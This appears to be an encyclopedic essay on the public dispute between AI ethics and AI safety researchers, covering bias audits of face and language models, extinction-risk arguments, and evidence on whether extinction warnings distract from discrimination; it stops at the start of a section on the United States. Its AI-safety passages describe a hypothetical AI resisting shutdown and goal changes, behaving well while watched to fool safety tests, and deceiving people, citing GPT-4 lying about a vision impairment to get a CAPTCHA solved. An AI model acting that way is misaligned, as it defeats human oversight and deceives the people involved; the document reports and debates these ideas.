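# Bias and discrimination in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

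## The two communities and what each fears most

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can harm people. The AI ethics community examines systems that companies and governments already use, especially those that discriminate, and asks who should be held responsible for the harm. The AI safety community works to keep advanced AI systems under human control and to prevent catastrophes, including human extinction. Since 2023, prominent people on each side have argued in public, often bitterly, over which of these harms deserve attention, funding and new laws.

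Outsiders can easily mistake "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for synonyms. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who was starting a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in November 2022 that he had done so until a few months earlier. He had since learned that the two groups "despise each other". Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, thinks this quip is exaggerated. His paper *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis.

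### Discrimination harm

Discrimination harm means worse treatment or worse results for people because of their race, sex, dialect, disability or another group trait. A system can cause it without anyone intending it, for instance because its builders trained it on examples in which some groups barely appear.

The best-known measurement concerned faces. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that took a photograph of a face and labelled it male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, asked how often the label was wrong, and for whom. Existing collections of test photographs were little help, since lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one and 86 percent of another. So the two researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist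 settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The error rates, in percent, came out like this:

| Software | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only the overall figure would not have known that the software failed on up to a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern among the South African portraits alone, where picture quality was high and fairly even, so poor photographs do not explain the gap.

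The worry was about police use of related software, since getting a politician's sex wrong does little harm in itself. Police face recognition networks already covered at least 117 million Americans. Officers were more likely to run such searches on African Americans, and earlier research had found the software less accurate on Black people, women and the young. Under those conditions, a high-confidence error can make an innocent person a suspect. The three products and their numbers are long out of date, but the method (breaking the error rate down by group, then by combinations of groups) became standard practice in the field.

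Today auditors more often test language models, the programs behind chatbots. Employers, lenders and housing services have begun to use these models to sort and advise people. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, borrowed a method from labour economists, who send employers matched fictitious applications under different names. They took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs.

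GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the set, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Human recruiters showed a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from the extra training companies give a model after it has learned from raw text. They count favouring either group as unequal treatment.

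The newest hiring evidence does not support the simple story that AI repeats old prejudice, but it does not justify complacency either, partly because the audits disagree. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women above men and put Black men last. Gao and colleagues found that a model of the same name preferred men. The two studies used different résumés, and one asked for a score out of 100 while the other asked for a yes or no.

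Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) studied this problem in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models in hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first moved a candidate's rank by about as much as any group difference, possibly more. They warn against treating the result as proof of fairness, since a name is a weak signal of race and their test could have missed small effects.

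Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten openly available models the same 260 statements in four kinds of English and recorded the probability each model assigned to words such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of the speaker. Across the ten models, negative words were more probable after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than after standard American English. For a prospective tenant writing in Pidgin, the increase was about 20 percent. However, the experiment measured word probabilities, not rental decisions. The effects were also only modestly larger than those from trivial differences, such as whether the speaker likes red or blue.

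Housing advice comes closer to a real outcome. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to recommend postcodes in four American cities to buyers who stated their race. In Chicago, two of the models recommended mostly Black, often poorer areas on the South Side to Black buyers with families, and mainly the better-off North Side to everyone else with the same wishes. The models were old when the study appeared, and most people do not tell a chatbot their race. On present evidence, a Black-sounding name does an applicant little or no harm with the newest models. The gaps that auditors still find tend to appear when something other than a name indicates race.

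AI ethics researchers see gaps of this size as urgent because the harm is happening now and small gaps add up when many employers buy the same model. In the VoxDev article, a drop of 1.4 points in Black men's chance of advancing amounts to roughly 150,000 men across the American workforce, even if firms used the tool only for entry-level jobs. The people affected are applicants, tenants and suspects, who did not choose the software and mostly cannot insist that a human decide instead.

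They also have trouble contesting the result. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and the pattern appears only across thousands. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had software rewrite consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 writing styles, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Differences between social groups stayed within half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time, and no complainant would find out. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out that few laws require audits of hiring software. Some applicants do get a hearing. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims of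 discrimination by race, sex and age.

### Loss of control

The AI safety community starts from a different danger. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The community's main technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend. (Which people is a fair question, and part of the dispute.)

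Häggström's case for worry begins with the claim that machines can in principle far exceed people in the abilities that matter for gaining power. Evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error, so the brain is unlikely to be the best possible design. Such machines may also come soon. In 2020 the most thorough forecast gave a median estimate of about three decades, but by 2024 many people in the leading companies were talking of less than ten years. Progress could speed up a great deal once AI systems can do AI research as well as people can.

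Safety researchers hold that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, which they call the orthogonality thesis. Their stock example is a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. Its intelligence would not make it prefer human welfare to paperclips, and very few of the goals a system might end up with put people first. If developers don't get the goal right, the system may end up with one that nobody chose.

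A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak system but dangerous in a strong one because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. A capable machine whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then make no more. It also has reason to gather money and computing power, to stop people from editing its goal, and to behave well while people can still stop it, which would make safety tests much less informative. It would not need a robot body, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve an "are you human?" puzzle for it. Häggström called such cases isolated and fairly harmless, but the fear is of a much stronger model with the same skill.

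Häggström concedes that the argument is not a mathematical proof. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a truly intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because a machine might know what people call wrong and have no motive to care. His reply seems right, but it shows only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

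People who fear extinction from AI think even a modest chance of it is enough to make it a priority. A one percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive gives an expected toll of 80 million deaths, more than almost any other danger on a government's list. Extinction also leaves nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas a society can withdraw a biased lending tool and compensate its victims, even if it often fails to. Some people in the community add longtermism, the view that our effect on the far future is a key moral priority, which raises the stakes further by counting everyone who would never be born. The argument works without longtermism, but it depends on the probability of extinction, and much of the dispute is about that number. Nobody can measure it as Buolamwini and Gebru measured error rates, and for someone who puts the chance at one in a billion, the same calculation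 gives eight deaths.

Many researchers don't fit on either side, though papers with authors from both sides remain uncommon. Gao, Jiang and Yan work in a finance department, and Priest works in a school of actuarial studies. Hana Samad, first author of the housing audit, works on the "AI Safety Track" of a laboratory inside the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks machines smarter than people are a graver threat than bias, but he also says that bias is happening now and needs urgent action.

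### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the slowdown call

Much of the dispute's history involves *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the race to build ever larger language models was a mistake. They wrote that text scraped from the web over-represents the views of dominant groups, and that there is too much of it for anyone to check. They also objected that training uses energy, and that the people harmed by the resulting climate damage are seldom those who benefit. In their view, a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without meaning anything by them, and that readers mistake for a speaker.

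Gebru was co-leading Google's AI ethics team at the time. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and she left in December 2020 after a dispute over that demand. Google said she resigned, but Gebru says the company fired her. Early in 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper.

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.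 To support its claim about risks, the letter referred to "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors promptly objected to being associated with the letter and its backers.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, followed with a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis were running companies that built the technology, which did not reassure the critics.

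The argument intensified again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within perhaps six months, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, but others in the industry did not. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was describing an open split.

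At the end of the month, Amodei, Musk and other executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House with President Trump. Two days later, in an interview introduced by Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru called the extinction warnings overblown and saw them as a bid by the companies to write their own rules.

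## The argument that extinction warnings distract from discrimination, and the replies

Critics of the extinction warnings usually make several accusations at once. The distraction argument is that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money and lawmaking away from present harms. Critics often add that extinction is speculation while discrimination is a fact, that the warnings serve the companies issuing them, and that the philosophy behind them undervalues people alive today. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, as several critics do.

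### Limited attention

On 31 March 2023, three days after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, but objected that alarm about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They also said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

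In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay that the newsletter AIPressRoom reposted, Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She suggested that companies could prove they are afraid by not releasing the tools they say could end humanity. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked for her opinion on superintelligence, she answered that the x-risk she worries about is the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included weapons that select human targets autonomously, as well as slower deaths among people who cannot get health care, housing or work because of an AI system.

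Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, made the point about law in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments about "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless and thought the wording directed regulators towards an imaginary apocalypse. They wrote that, meanwhile, police were arresting the wrong people and AI systems were discriminating in housing, criminal justice and health care.

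Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, sees a moral failing as well as a practical one. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that if people act only on a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world, they imply that threats that reach only Black people, women, disabled people and low-wage workers don't matter.

The usual reply is that societies handle several risks at once. A coastal government can build sea walls against this winter's floods and cut emissions to protect people living in 2080, and few would accuse it of betraying those who face floods now. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of AI risk. He grants that time and money are limited, but he thinks this favours a joint approach because specialists who work separately waste effort. Early decisions about a technology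 also limit later ones, so people writing rules for current AI systems have reason to consider future systems too.

That reply shows that a person can consistently hold both concerns, which few of the critics deny, but it doesn't rule out competition between them in practice. Sea walls and emission cuts draw on the same budget, and a parliament has limited time in each session. The claim about scarce attention concerns what editors, donors and legislators do, so only evidence about their behaviour can settle it.

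Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, also say that existential risk diverts attention, because people give a frightening story more weight than the evidence for it deserves. They find it plausible that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are each at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity. If so, they argue, it is inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about the others. They give no probabilities for the comparison, and a safety researcher could accept it and conclude that governments should do more about all four.

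### Speculation and fact

Hanna and Bender go further than calling extinction unlikely. They wrote in their 2024 article that language models "have no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and dismissed as junk science a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. If they are right, a machine that escapes human control is a fantasy, and there is no point in asking how probable it is.

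Their premise that AI models cannot reason is no longer credible. During 2026, models settled research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed some of the proofs line by line. Philosophers can still argue about whether the models understand what they write. These results remove one reason for dismissing the risk of extinction, but they do not establish that the danger is real, because a system could prove theorems and have no tendency to seize power. The case for worry also depends on the claims about goals and self-preservation that Häggström sets out, and mathematical proofs are not evidence for those.

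Some sceptics never relied on the premise. In September 2026 Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that viewers need not worry about that scenario. Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued his account of opinion inside the companies. But he thinks a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse.

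Price's paper is mainly a reply to this kind of dismissal, in particular a 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". Price says the editors overlooked a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart attack patients, because sending home the wrong patient is so dangerous. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. For extinction, the worse mistake is to ignore a real danger, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk.

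Price puts rough numbers on this. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers told the commission investigating the disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. Because extinction would kill eight billion people rather than seven, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

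One objection is that the engineers had data, while nobody has any about superintelligence. Price answers that the engineers had no large trials either, and that risk managers must often rely on rough expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, however improbable the disaster. Price accepts this point about tiny probabilities but says that the figures experts give for AI are far from tiny.

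His principle is sound, and *Nature*'s editors had no good answer to it. But if the chance of extinction is one in ten million, the expected toll is 800 deaths, which would justify a research programme yet would hardly put extinction ahead of discrimination on a government's list. Extinction ranks high only on estimates such as ten percent. Those are expert judgements, and the critics dispute whether to trust the experts.

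The evidence for discrimination is better, though it also varies. Nobody seriously disputes the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in 2018. The results of the latest hiring audits differ on which group loses out, and on whether any does.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Gebru attributes the warnings to commercial motives. In her October interview with Goodman, she said that executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She argued that they do this while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. This matters to applicants rejected by a screening tool because they can already sue under discrimination law, while rules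 for superintelligence are still to be written and the companies expect to help write them.

In November Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings contain a "coded message". As she interprets it, the message is that the right people will bring utopia if they control the machine, and anyone else will bring the apocalypse. She connected the latest round of warnings with defence contracts and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Bender had made a similar accusation in May. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats her comment to the BBC that the companies point to future dangers so that people overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

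Jecker and her co-authors make a milder accusation that is harder to refute. They speak of a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest such as money tends to distort someone's judgement. The person need not intend this or even notice it.

The blogger Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues first that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. By his account, over half put the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or more. Some 72 percent wanted safety research given higher priority. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs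 an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

Alexander also shows that some executives were worried long before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Other people have been willing to give up money to issue warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

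Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots. Gebru's own account gives him some support. She told Duran that in 2015, the year Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, she asked him why he feared AI so much. She also said that the companies had been amplifying their warnings ahead of their share sales, and that they now use the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. If the warnings count as self-serving in both cases, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against her theory.

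The survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Hanna and Bender would also deny that an academic post makes someone independent, since they complain that industry funds too much university research.

More importantly, Alexander mostly answers a claim about motives, but Gebru's complaint is also about effects. An executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer voluntary standards to lawsuits. A better test is what the person giving the warning asks for. David Krueger, a safety researcher who helped set up the British government's institute for studying AI risks, wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He has suggested that stopping production of advanced AI chips would be the surest way to end the race.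 No AI company would gain from that. The voluntary standards that executives signed at the White House in September fit Gebru's account much better.

### People alive now and people in the far future

In their 2023 statement, Gebru, Bender and colleagues called longtermism a dangerous ideology because, they said, it ignores the harm that AI systems already do. Gebru later wrote a paper on the subject with the philosopher Émile Torres, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. It covers a group of overlapping movements, and the L stands for longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that many of the same people were involved in several of the movements, and that listing every movement each time had become unmanageable. Gebru said in the same piece that she was mainly interested in eugenics, the project of improving humanity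 by controlling who has children. She wanted to trace its influence on the people trying to build artificial general intelligence, including why they want it and what they imagine it will do.

Jecker and her co-authors make the more philosophical argument that a theory that adds up welfare across millions of future generations can justify almost any sacrifice by the few billion people alive today. They report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism would move resources from the global poor towards preventing extinction. They doubt that a movement made up largely of young, white, university-educated men from rich countries can speak for all humanity. They also argue that extinction does not wrong the people who would never be born, because those people never exist.

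None of this applies to people who expect AI to kill them personally. Nate Soares, who with Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a book calling for an international ban on building superintelligence, told The Spectator that his best guess is that a child born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Coxon's five-year timeline is even shorter. If either is even roughly right, the victims would include today's applicants, tenants and suspects, and a person can object to their deaths without any theory about future generations.

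This reply depends on the forecasts. Anyone who expects the danger late in the century, or gives it a fraction of a percent chance, will find the case much weaker without future generations. Some arguments also rely on longtermist reasoning without mentioning it. When Gebru suggested to Musk in 2015 that climate change was the real existential risk, he answered that climate change would not kill every human and AI could. For people alive now, a disaster that kills nine in ten is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody. The difference becomes enormous only if the survivors' potential descendants are counted.

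### How the critics differ

The critics disagree about how policymakers should treat the extinction question. Hanna and Bender want them to drop it. Buolamwini says she is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems", and would begin with a ban on autonomous weapons. Jecker and her co-authors want governments to take extinction seriously alongside bias, privacy and the benefits of AI, which puts them close to Price despite their complaint about distraction. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that work on present harms would also lower the long-term danger.

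The critics also disagree about which present harm matters most. The journalist Kelsey Piper has observed that their leading example has moved from algorithmic bias to weapons and swarms of AI agents. She is right that some articles no longer put bias first. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, opens her case with data centres and "AI war machines".

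But these critics have discussed weapons before. The essay *AI Risks* (2023) listed racist policing and sexist résumé screening alongside automated warfare and killer robots. Buolamwini was talking about lethal weapons by January 2024, and that month Gebru discussed technology's role in Israel's campaign in Gaza on The Nation's podcast *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*.

Piper's description does not fit well with what Gebru has said. Even the 2023 statement began its list of harms with labour and data theft, not bias. She was still talking about bias in August 2026, when she said in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet text models learn from "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". In October she talked about liability, and in November about share sales, defence contracts and the environmental harm from data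 centres. She seems to choose her examples to suit the occasion, and agent swarms are not prominent among them.

This variety is a problem for the argument about scarce attention. If an article about extinction takes space that discrimination needs, so does an article about data centres. The critics could answer that data centres, unlike superintelligence, are already harming people. But that answer no longer depends on attention being scarce, and it raises again the question of how much weight a danger deserves before it has hurt anyone.

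## Evidence on whether attention to extinction displaces attention to bias

The distraction argument could be right about governments and wrong about the public, or the other way round. Experiments have tested only the effect on readers. For journalists, donors and ministers, the evidence is a handful of spending figures and government documents, and it is hard to work out why a change happened.

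### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick out favorable results afterwards.

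The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

All participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In the third, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared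 with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

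Only the two differences in the top row and the 0.18 below them remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The headlines changed people's views of existential risk as expected. In the first study they also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction.

The figure of −0.42 is the one result that supports the critics. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. This looked like a solid finding before the correction, but afterwards the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Missing the cut-off by 0.001 is not enough to dismiss the result, but the third study gives a better reason to doubt it. With 1,800 more people, that study found a small, non-significant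 difference in the other direction. It was not an exact repeat, since its participants were all American and rated every statement, while those in the second study rated one picked at random. The drop could be real under some conditions, but so far no study has replicated it.

In the third study, people rated immediate risks well above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, and reading about extinction did not change that order. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising, since existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps many participants did not take the scenario literally, or the ten-point scale left them no room to rate extinction higher.

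The paper's title is a little stronger than its data support. Hoes and Gilardi found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, and failing to find an effect in a survey doesn't prove there is none. A larger limitation is that participants could rate both dangers a nine, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't show the effect of years of coverage, and the experiments didn't directly measure effects on grants or laws, which are what Buolamwini, Hanna and Bender complained about. The experiments do provide some evidence against one way grants and laws could be affected, in which voters lose interest in bias and politicians follow them.

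### Media and money

Spring 2023 offers a rough natural test, because extinction became news within a few weeks. If it drove out other worries, interest in bias should have fallen soon afterwards, but Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose. Searches for Buolamwini, Gebru and Whittaker held roughly steady or rose, and Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. Copyright may have been an exception, because searches for it tended to dip when searches for extinction went up, although they grew over the period as a whole.

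Grants for work on AI's present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the dispute, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, but gave no deadline.

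None of this is strong evidence. ChatGPT had raised interest in all AI topics, so interest in bias might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings. Foundations take months to approve a grant, and Ford may have decided on the August awards before the spring. Ford also already supported both groups, so some other donors were more likely to be distracted. The figures stop in 2023, so they rule out a quick collapse but not a slower decline.

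The clearest later loss of money came from government cuts rather than attention to extinction. By April 2025 the Trump administration had cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025). Google uses a scale of skin tones developed by Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, to make its cameras and image tools work for darker-skinned people. Without mentioning extinction, Monk told the reporter that funding for such projects could well fall "when the political mood shifts" and when companies are in a hurry to sell.

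### Britain takes bias off its institute's list

Governments at first addressed both concerns together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as the dangers of very capable models. The British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, focused more on catastrophic risks. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better placed to deal with bias. Attention to catastrophe seems to have displaced attention to bias, at least on the summit's agenda.

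The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four things the new institute would test for: misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control, and harm to society. The last includes "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". So the government made studying discrimination part of a new public body's work when official worry about extinction was at its most visible.

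That ended on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better described the priorities the staff had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had even invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases.

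The language ministers used gives the distraction argument some support. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that bias was not among the institute's concerns, then wrote that it would concentrate on "the most serious risks". That sounds like the AI safety community, which tends to rank dangers by their worst case.

The dangers Kyle listed, though, were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Criminals commit the last two every day. Britain was mainly shifting its attention from discrimination to crime and national security, rather than from a present harm to a speculative one. Loss of control also became less prominent. Meyer went too far in thinking that the institute had dropped it, since Kyle's letter ends by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore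 them. But the warning appears only in the last paragraph, which suggests that extinction was not the government's main concern.

Outsiders mostly explained the change by politics. Meyer saw Britain falling in line with President Trump. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, pointed to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and saw a turn towards military and security uses of AI. From the safety side, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* argued that governments increasingly treated AI as a form of national power, and that some people had come to associate the word "safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject. Commercial hopes also played a part. Kyle said the changes would help "unleash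 AI and grow the economy", and on the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to bring its models into public services.

Kyle said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, and the summit's organisers had given a similar assurance in 2023. His main example was a grant scheme. According to DSIT's own review, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme paid out just over £465,000 to four projects and finished in March 2025, within weeks of his letter. All four projects found some bias in the systems they studied. One had language models rank near-identical CVs and found racial and gender preferences that changed with the job on offer.

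The institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned another £240 million for it over the following four years. Its budget for that one year was about 140 times what the fairness scheme spent in its lifetime. Britain also spent money on fairness outside the scheme, and most of the institute's money would have gone on other things even under the old remit. Still, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had good grounds for saying in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether any plan remained.

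### The United States drops safety and fairness together

In Washington, concern for safety and concern for fairness declined at the same time. If safety were displacing fairness, one would expect concern for safety to have grown as concern for fairness fell.

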